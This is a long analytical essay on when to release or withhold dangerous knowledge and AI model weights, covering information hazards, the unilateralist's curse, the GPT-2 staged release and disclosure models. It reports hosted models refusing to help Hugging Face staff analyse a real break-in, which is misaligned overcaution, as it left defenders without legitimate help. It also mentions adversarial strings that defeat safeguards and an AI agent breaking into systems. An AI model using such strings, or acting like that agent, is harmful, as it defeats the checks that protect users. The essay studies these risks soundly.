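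Repairing a flaw in widely used software involves both rules. Finding the flaw and writing the repair are best shots, since one good programmer can do them for everybody, so a larger audience helps. But each organization has to install the repair itself. If one hospital's neglected computer gives an intruder access to a shared network, the network is only as safe as that computer. Openness can help programmers write repairs faster, but it may not get the slowest organizations to install them.

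Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, calculated how much effort each side makes when attackers follow the best-shot rule and defenders the weakest-link rule. In their solution, only one attacker makes any effort, and all the defenders make the same effort, because any effort beyond the weakest defender's would be wasted. If every person on both sides values winning at $100, the attacker spends $25, each defender spends $25, and the attack succeeds half the time. A thousand defenders would therefore spend $25,000 in total against an attacker who spends $25.

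In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, the number of attackers doesn't affect the odds of success, because the attackers all share one prize, and once one of them attacks, the rest can leave the work to him. In the welfare sum, a large audience is dangerous because it contains more attackers. The welfare sum better suits extortionists who each want a ransom, or people with private grudges, because they don't hold back when someone else attacks, so each adds a separate chance of success.

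The roles can also reverse, as Chowdhury and Topolyan observe, when intelligence agencies hunt for terrorists. The agencies' success depends on their best effort, because one agency's discovery can expose the plot, while the plotters depend on their weakest link, because the capture of any one of them may give the others away. A plotter who gets expert advice from an AI model instead of from accomplices would leave fewer people for the police to find.

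Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a worried islander could build a dyke all the way round his own land. On a square island with two owners, each holding half, the careful one would have to build on three sides instead of two. His neighbour could then rely on the dividing dyke and build only along his own two sides of coast. Together they would build five lengths of dyke, when four would have protected the whole island.

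The same objection applies to hazardous knowledge. A hospital that disconnects its most important machines from the shared network no longer depends on other users to keep those machines safe. If everyone can do this easily, a harm to all becomes separate harms to single victims, and the size of the audience matters less. Computers are easier to isolate than people, who would struggle to live apart for long to avoid an epidemic.

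### Weak links in the economy

Jones, an economist at Stanford, has extended the idea from dykes and networks to whole economies. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links will slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Producing almost anything involves many tasks, and failing at one can spoil the rest. Jones's slides on the same subject cite the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because of a faulty rubber seal, and supply chains during Covid-19.

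Improving one link in a chain of tasks does little good if the others stay the same. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even if AI made all software free, total output would not rise by much. Large gains require machines that can do nearly all the tasks, whereas an attacker needs to break only one link.

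A simple formula shows how lopsided this can be. Let x be the amount of working software compared with today's, and let total output, also compared with today's, be

1 / (0.98 + 0.02/x)

If software accounts for 2% of the economy, the loss from disabling most of it is many times the gain from having unlimited software. Unlimited software raises output by 2%. If attackers disable 90% of software, so that x is 0.1, output falls by 15%. If they disable 99%, output falls by 66%.

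In the welfare sum, b would then stay small for years while h is already large, which lowers the number of people with whom it is safe to share. As examples of such harm, Jones describes an attacker using an AI with superhuman programming skill to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. These examples show how the damage could happen but not how likely it is. The damage also depends on how soon people can repair the link or find a way around it. A bank that restores its records from a backup within a day loses a day's work, while a virus that escapes from a laboratory can keep spreading after the laboratory is secure again.

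### What else the attacker needs

An attack also fails if any of its steps fails. If the method and its rival complements, such as equipment, are separate hurdles, then p, the chance of clearing both, is the product of the chances of clearing each.

The p of 1% might come from a 10% chance of working out the method and a 10% chance of getting and mastering the equipment. Publishing the method would then raise p to 10% and cut the safe audience from 100,000 people to 10,000. Even perfectly clear instructions could not raise p above 10%, because users would still need the equipment. If suppliers checked their customers and cut the chance of getting and mastering the equipment to 0.5%, p would be 0.5% even with the method published, and the safe audience would be 200,000. Controlling a rival complement, such as the equipment, can therefore more than offset the release of the knowledge.

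A costly complement may also lower a, because some people will not try. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, each considers the ratio of the cost of effort to the value of winning. If the attacker's ratio is higher, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attempts. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. So a publication that halves the attacker's costs may change nothing, or it may lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

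A fall in *a* does not always make people safer, because the attackers who give up may be the ones who would have failed anyway. If nine-tenths of the attackers drop out but everyone likely to succeed is in the remaining tenth, *a* falls to a tenth, *p* rises tenfold, and the danger stays the same.

Scarcity has a stronger effect when it limits the number of attempts. With 10 million recipients, the table shows 100 attackers and a harm of $632 per person. If only two of them can get the equipment, and each still has a 1% chance of success, the harm falls to about $20 per person. It stays there however many more people learn the method, because the ability to attack is now rival even though the knowledge is still nonrival.

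### Rare weapons and common ones

Nuclear weapons are an example of such scarcity, since they need material that few states can produce. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) argued that they were manageable because there were in effect two groups to watch, and third parties could verify what they did. Even so, he thought the world had barely avoided disaster. He asked what would happen if 8 billion people each had a red button.

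If each of two holders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.2%. To keep the risk that low with 8 billion holders, each one's chance would have to be about 1 in 4 trillion. Jones is more hopeful about competition between the United States and China, because two governments can negotiate and check on each other, as they did over nuclear weapons.

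The comparison with a button assumes that having the AI is nearly the same as having the weapon. In Jones's example, somebody pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it to design a lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms. But the company selling the subscription can refuse the request, and a user who got the design would still have to make the virus. Most people with the chatbot would not have a working weapon, and judging how many would requires trials and expert forecasts.

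Still, the chance of at least one success can be substantial even when p is small. With 8 billion recipients and the original figure for a, that chance would be 55% even if p fell from 1% to 0.001%.

Jones's formal models of growth and risk leave out the number of attackers. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), using an advanced AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is here the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is a fixed risk per year. The size of the population cancels out because everybody gains from the growth and everybody dies in the disaster. With growth of 10% a year, a δ of 1% and a common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With a δ of 2%, it is best not to start. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential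 Risk?* (2025), spending on safety reduces the risk, but the risk still does not rise with the number of people who have access. A fixed risk makes sense if the danger is a superintelligent system with its own aims, but the risk from misuse would be roughly a × M × p. If misuse made up most of the total risk, doubling the number of users could raise δ from 1% to 2% and change the best choice from 40 years of use to none.

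## Theory: information hazards and the problem of many holders

The welfare sum assumes that somebody decides how many people receive a dangerous item. In practice, dangerous knowledge can spread through a hint or an example as well as through full instructions, and several people who have never met may each be able to release it.

### Kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for such risks. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The paper catalogues these risks but does not estimate how common or serious they are. Five of its types concern knowledge that an attacker could use.

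- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the combination of a safe.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which made it more likely that others would succeed in building one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that people could already have found. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.
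- A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, perhaps without noticing. A child may copy a bad role model, and a firm may copy the way a rival organizes its work.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Able academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and the subject then goes unstudied.

A trained AI model poses data hazards, because it can reproduce facts stored in its parameters, and idea hazards, because it can suggest an approach to someone who has none. It can also create an attention hazard by picking out the most promising of many known methods for a user who asks. It poses template hazards only in part, because it can demonstrate a way of writing programs, but its weights don't contain a laboratory's working habits or a technician's manual skill. Signalling hazards come from the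 developer's conduct. A company that announces a model too dangerous to release tells its rivals that it has something powerful, even if nobody outside the company gets the weights.

Bostrom has a separate category for information systems that work as designed but serve a harmful purpose, such as a government database that a later dictator inherits. Misuse of a model fits at least as well there, because a model also does work for its user. Bostrom's definition also covers only true information, whereas a model's answers may be false, and false answers may waste an attacker's time.

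### What one more finding adds

The danger of a true finding depends on what attackers already know. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued against sorting biological findings into safe ones to publish and dangerous ones to hide. Much of biology helps both doctors and attackers, and most findings add only a little to what is already public.

They also thought that the right degree of openness depends on who the likely attackers are. A sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency, can obtain substitutes when access is restricted. If all the likely attackers are sophisticated, publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because they already know it or soon will, and defenders can use it too. An opportunistic attacker acts only if the capability is cheap and easy to get. If there are many opportunistic attackers, publicizing even an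 easily discovered fact can be risky, because most of them would never have found it.

Lewis and colleagues compared a dangerous project to a puzzle whose hardest piece is the most hazardous to reveal. Suppose an attacker needs three pieces of information and has a 50% chance of finding each of the first two and a 1% chance of finding the third. The chance of finding all three is 0.25%. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises it to 0.5%, and publishing the hard one raises it to 25%. If the easy pieces are already public, publishing the hard one raises the chance from 1% to 100%. The hard piece may be unwritten know-how for a technique rather than an experimental result. Information that replaces a resource attackers are short of can be especially hazardous.

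Openness and secrecy can both backfire. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that such weapons must be useful and began its own programme. Secrecy can keep defenders from learning how serious a threat is, as happened when researchers withheld details of a supposedly new toxin that existing antitoxins turned out to neutralize. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended disclosing information in the way that most favours defenders over attackers, for example by checking who gets access or not drawing attention to possible misuse. They also advised deciding early whether to publish a finding, because a public dispute over publication draws attention to it.

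### One release supplies everyone

When ten people know the same secret, any one of them can end the secrecy for all by publishing it, whereas someone who gives away a bar of gold leaves other owners' bars locked up. Publication follows the best-shot rule, so the holder most eager to publish decides for everyone.

Suppose that n people hold an item and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each wants what is best for everyone and judges the matter alone. If each wrongly decides to release it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, just as a crowd of attackers may all fail. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

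1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Holders | Chance of release if q is 1% | Chance of release if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the goods are worth. The unilateralist's curse can occur even if nobody is selfish or biased. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

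The size of q depends on how harmful release would be. In the model, each holder's estimate is the true value of release plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each holder has a 16% chance of thinking release worthwhile, and with five holders the chance of release is 58%. If the true value is −3, only about 1 holder in 740 makes this mistake, and with five holders the chance of release is less than 1%. A small group is therefore fairly safe with an obviously very harmful item, but with 500 holders the chance of release is about 50%, even when the true value is −3.

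### Remedies and objections

Holders can pool their evidence before anyone acts, but they may not know who the others are, and explaining the problem to them may spread the secret. If a holder can't consult the others, her decision to release matters only when all of them have decided against it, and in that case she has probably overestimated the benefit. She should therefore require a higher estimate before releasing than she would if she were the only holder. In a version of the model where good and bad items are equally likely, a lone holder should release anything she values above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two holders and to 1 for each of four.

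Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could manage such calculations, and also proposed rules under which holders may keep their opinions but must defer in their actions. Holders could follow existing law, take a vote, or release an item only if they expect a majority would approve. If five holders each have a 16% chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve release about 3% of the time, whereas at least one would wrongly release the item 58% of the time if each acted alone. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen holder decide, such as the tallest, would cut the risk to 16%. American microbiologists made such a collective decision in 1974, when they paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines.

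Deciding who should vote is harder. If only people able to release the item can vote, the electorate excludes those who thought it too dangerous to develop, and so leans towards release.

The formula overstates the risk if holders tend to make the same mistakes. If ten holders work in two laboratories, and everyone in a laboratory thinks alike, they make only two independent judgements. With q at 5%, the chance of release is then about 10% instead of 40%. But a vote among the holders does not prevent a mistake that most of them share.

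Deference can also suppress useful disclosures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour their principle. They argued that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also suggested that scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, and that the curse may have corrected for this. If so, the case for deference is stronger today, because science now rewards people for being first.

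Requiring everyone's consent creates the reverse problem. Suppose ten laboratories hold data that would help doctors, and each can veto its release. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the data have a 40% chance of staying hidden. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but it requires holders to know about each other and to accept the result.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared uses such as mass-produced disinformation. It planned to release larger versions in stages, an approach that depended on other researchers' willingness to wait. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reconstructs what happened from interviews with many of those involved.

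OpenAI alone held the weights, but most of the techniques were public, and training a copy took roughly $25,000 to $50,000 worth of computing power. Anyone with some skill and access to that much computing power could become another holder. Google gave free computing time to several groups that tried to train a copy. One recipient thought Google wanted to advertise its chips.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had made a copy and intended to publish it. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more enticing, an example of an attention hazard. His views shifted after a call with OpenAI's staff, but he was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that this model would do little damage but that the field needed a habit of caution before more dangerous ones arrived.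 Leahy kept his copy private, and it later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

Hugging Face and AI21, two companies working on similar models, followed OpenAI's timetable, and Nvidia withheld the weights of a larger model. But in August two graduate students at Brown University published a model roughly equivalent to the one OpenAI was withholding, and in September a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one. OpenAI released the withheld model in November.

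This fits the formula's prediction, since several groups waited and one was enough to end the wait. Shevlane still counted the policy a partial success, because for about four to seven months a malicious user could not have downloaded a comparable model. The case also shows how hard it is to pool judgements. Neither the students nor the Salesforce team consulted OpenAI's policy staff before publishing, although the students had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and got no reply. Many researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast about a breakthrough, and this signalling problem made them less willing to cooperate.

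The GPT-2 case is much weaker evidence that the release was a mistake. By November OpenAI had found that the feared disinformation had not appeared on public platforms, so the students may have judged the danger correctly. Some participants also wanted scientific credit or sales of computing time, motives that the model of well-meaning holders leaves out.

### If a method is easy and nobody can unlearn it

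A delay of a few months helps if defences can improve in that time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considered a discovery against which no defence is developed. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

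Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

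In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. Scarcity of nuclear material would no longer be a barrier, so secrecy would only delay people from making bombs. A physicist who discovered the method could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would eventually discover it themselves. Bostrom called censorship "at best a stopgap measure".

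Persuasion and deterrence would not be enough either. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Halving their number would still leave thousands. Other black balls might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, and protecting against those would require stronger global governance.

Bostrom saw extremely effective policing as the only general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while software looked for suspicious behaviour and alerted human officers. He estimated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He left open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true and whether such a system would be desirable overall, and warned that it could protect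 despots from rebellion. But he argued that building it would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. One could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but this would risk creating what he called "turnkey totalitarianism".

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity matters a great deal if a disaster requires hundreds of attackers, but very little if one is enough. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

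In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom's urn makes invention look too random. Researchers could map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. Bostrom had partly allowed for this, since he recommended that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which requires some idea of which technologies are coming. A detailed map would also be an attention hazard, because it would show attackers where to look.

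Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule may radicalize people and so create more of the attackers that surveillance is meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. A fictional example isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the possibility undermines any calculation that assumes a fixed number of attackers. Surveillance also spreads dangerous knowledge, because officers can't recognize preparations for an attack unless they know what the preparations look like. Every monitoring station therefore adds to the number of people who hold that knowledge.

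### Who decides what is hazardous

Officials who can declare knowledge hazardous may use that power to hide their own failures. Bostrom's earlier article quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders their status and makes them quick to see publication as a threat. The definition of an information hazard does not prevent this abuse, because people disagree about which harms count. For example, they disagree about whether a method for getting around a government's internet filter is harmful. Bostrom remarked that, from a criminal's point of view, the possibility of the police learning his location is an information hazard.

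The reply is that calling something a hazard does not justify suppressing it. Bostrom thought the best response is often to do nothing, because information has such large benefits and ignorance has dangers of its own. Where partial information misleads people, the remedy may be to publish more. Societies can also spend less on looking for certain facts without forbidding anyone to discuss them. When a restriction does seem necessary, its supporters can be asked to show that the information would add to what attackers could already find. But outsiders can't check this without seeing the evidence, so the objection is strongest where only the people who impose the secrecy can judge it.

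## Theory: models of who gains from release and who is delayed by withholding

Withholding a dangerous item delays only the people who have no other way to get something like it. If a company keeps a powerful AI model to itself, a foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights, train an equivalent or use a rival's model. A volunteer who maintains software that hospitals depend on may be unable to do any of these. Attackers and defenders often differ in their substitute access, meaning other routes to a comparable capability when one source is closed. The welfare sum counted everyone who receives an item, but only the people who would otherwise have gone without it affect whether releasing it is wise.

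### Arguments from 2020 to 2024

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out the main factors in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after the dispute over GPT-2. Like Lewis and colleagues, they expected publishing a finding to add little if attackers would have had it anyway. It also adds little if attackers can't use it. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. In AI, who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new idea helps strong research groups that were already close to it, while a trained model's weights help people who could not have paid to train it.

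How much defenders gain from release depends partly on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists and what it costs to spread. Software defenders are well placed to gain, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and automatic updates can deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

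Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembled the locks, because it exploits habits that people have good reason to keep. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a business can't easily train its staff to distrust familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, but did not weigh the other benefits of publishing research.

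Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied these factors to models more capable than those of the time in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and argued that releasing the weights would tend to favour attackers. Repairs to a model are slow and seldom complete, partly because researchers don't understand well how models work internally. Users may also decline a safety update because it often removes a capability, whereas a repair to ordinary software usually makes it better for its owner. A malicious user therefore has a reason to keep the old version.

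Release can also weaken models that stay closed. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that defeated safeguards and also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Release also spares users the cost of training. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. They called their conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and the use.

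Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined seven studies of misuse, including one by Seger and colleagues, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They wanted analysts to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older tools such as web search. In their framework, analysts name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties.

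They applied this to two threats. They found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used other search tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without any skill make such pictures and the developers could not prevent this.

The judgement about software fitted the models of early 2024. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that two years later Mozilla used an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. An open-weight model that capable could add much more to the risk than the models Kapoor and colleagues assessed. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, since Seger and colleagues were mostly writing about future models and Kapoor and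 colleagues about existing ones.

Marginal risk has since become the usual standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in its favour. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with three Chinese open-weight models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). But Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

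*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out a weakness in the standard. If developers compare each new open model only with existing ones, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. For example, if each release raises an attacker's chance of success to 10% above its previous level, ten releases raise it to about 2.6 times the original. Shevlane and Dafoe had proposed that researchers ignore the likelihood that somebody else will publish and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule avoids the gradual climb if the field follows it, but otherwise a developer who holds back gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm.

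### Deadlines for software repairs

The newest models extend an older one about software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the program's vendor first and the public later. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long that delay should be. In their model, a social planner sets a protected period before the flaw is made public, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Vendors typically release patches later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the period to hurry them.

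Suppose, for example, that patching a flaw in t months costs the vendor 36/t thousand dollars, because faster work is more expensive, and that attacks in the meantime cause losses of 4t thousand dollars. If the vendor bears only a quarter of those losses, it minimizes 36/t + t and patches after six months. The total cost to society, 36/t + 4t, is lowest if the vendor patches after three months, when it is $24,000 instead of $30,000. Patching that early leaves the vendor $3,000 worse off, so a three-month deadline will succeed if public disclosure of the unpatched flaw would cost the vendor more than that.

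Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. The planner can set a shorter period if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, but this may harm users who can't. The software industry has largely settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more for users to install the patch.

A protected period helps only if attackers don't find the flaw during it. In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a hacker decides whether to search for flaws, and disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy. A hacker who can easily find a flaw learns little from an announcement. AI makes searching easier, so keeping individual flaws secret protects people less than it used to, and who has the AI that finds them matters more.

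### Who waits longest for a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models that choice for a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can adopt one of four policies:

- controlled access, in which it hosts the model and decides who may use it
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
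- immediate open weights with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

Under controlled access, outsiders look for substitutes. Each group finds one at an acquisition rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, attackers who could steal the weights at a rate of 0.30 and obtain a comparable foreign model at 0.65 would have a combined rate of 0.95.

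The model assumes that these rates stay constant however long a group has been searching, so the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that chance is 39% for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders.

Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage if and only if their λ is higher than the defenders'. Commey measures access in years, discounting later years at a rate of 0.35, so having the model from the start is worth 2.86 years. Under restriction, the attackers can expect 2.09 years and the defenders 1.90. Releasing the weights gives both groups 2.86 years, which removes the attackers' advantage but gives them 0.77 years more than restriction would.

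Commey acknowledges that the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows which quantity an argument about delay depends on. A laboratory that says it is giving defenders more time is making an assumption about two rates that it has probably never estimated.

If q is the capability that a group gets from the model, release raises the group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

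With q at 1 for everyone, the gains after one year are as follows.

| Group | λ | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 1.00 |

Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full amount, because they would hardly ever have found a substitute. Their gain can easily outweigh the defenders' lead over the sophisticated attackers. If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands, release does 0.11 units more good than harm between those two groups. Release then makes people less safe overall if opportunistic attackers as a group do more than 11% as much harm with each unit as sophisticated attackers do, even before counting the harm from being unable to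 recall the weights.

The table may exaggerate the gain for people with little skill, since their q is also likely to be lower. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone consists of people with a high q and a low λ. An AI model that does more of the work for its user extends the zone to less skilled people.

Defenders may find substitutes well before attackers do if they are large technology companies with their own AI researchers. In Commey's example, λ is 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders. After a year, release has added 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability, 3.7 times the 0.22 it has added to the defenders'.

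### When release beats control

As sophisticated attackers get better at finding substitutes, controlled access prevents less harm. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there may be a threshold rate of substitution above which release is better than control. Suppose that sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the start, and that release brings benefits worth 40 units after subtracting opportunistic misuse and the loss from being unable to reverse the release. Control is better only if it prevents more than 40 of the 100 units.

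Under control, attackers still do a fraction λ/(λ + 0.35) of the harm, again with a discount rate of 0.35. That fraction reaches 60% when λ is 0.525, or an average wait of 1.9 years. Release is better if attackers would, on average, find a substitute sooner than that.

Such a threshold doesn't always exist. If opportunistic misuse would do more harm than release would do good for everyone else, control is better even against a state that already has an equivalent model, because it still keeps the model from opportunistic attackers. If the benefits were 120 units instead of 40, release would be better even if control kept the model from sophisticated attackers permanently.

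Safeguards that users can remove may still be worth including. They won't stop sophisticated attackers, but they may deter opportunistic ones, though they also hinder some legitimate work. Commey's starting values assume that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the defensive benefit by 13%. The 62% seems too high, since an opportunistic attacker may only need to download a copy from which someone else has already removed the safeguards.

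### How long a head start lasts

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish and τ is the length of the window in years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's starting values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a three-month window succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. An endless window would succeed only 72% of the time, because in the other cases the attackers find a substitute first.

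Slow defenders gain much less. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and lengthening it raises that chance by almost nothing. Helping defenders work faster would raise it far more. Commey therefore recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches, instead of a date.

Restrictions can also slow defenders when they need help. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Its staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its internal research models, which was running tests with reduced safeguards. Commey notes that the case does not show how often such refusals happen,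 and that releasing weights would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

### What the simulation can show

Commey ranked the four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These shares are fractions of a set of made-up cases, not probabilities, and they change with the range that Commey allows for each input. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it is nearly level with safeguarded open weights, at 33.4%. In 118 of the 642 cases where a defender-first window came first, its lead was negligible.

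The table shows which inputs change the ranking. For each input, it gives the share of cases in which controlled access is best when that input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' rate of finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
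| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off losses from a controlled system, such as a break-in at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

So the speed of substitution, which gives the model its name, affects the choice less than opportunistic misuse or the ordinary benefits of access. Someone deciding whether to release a model might learn more from counting the attackers whom public access would newly enable than from studying what foreign governments can already do. This ranking also depends on Commey's ranges, since an input with a wider range can change the result more.

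### The race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues leave out substitutes and look closely at how attackers and defenders use a model. In their game, a laboratory first chooses a release policy, and a defender and an attacker then compete over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to the flaw.

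Each round of the game lasts a week, and a better AI model raises each step's chance of success per round. The laboratory can give a new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks earlier, or withhold it from both.

Landolt and colleagues find that when the attacker and defender always have the same model, better models lead to more attacks. Attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as the shared model advances from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare, which is negative because it counts losses, barely rises, from −13.79 to −13.22.

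Each step's chance of success explains much of this. A step with a 25% chance of success per week takes four weeks on average. The average waits for a single flaw, with one week for shipping, add up to these times.

| Model in use | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
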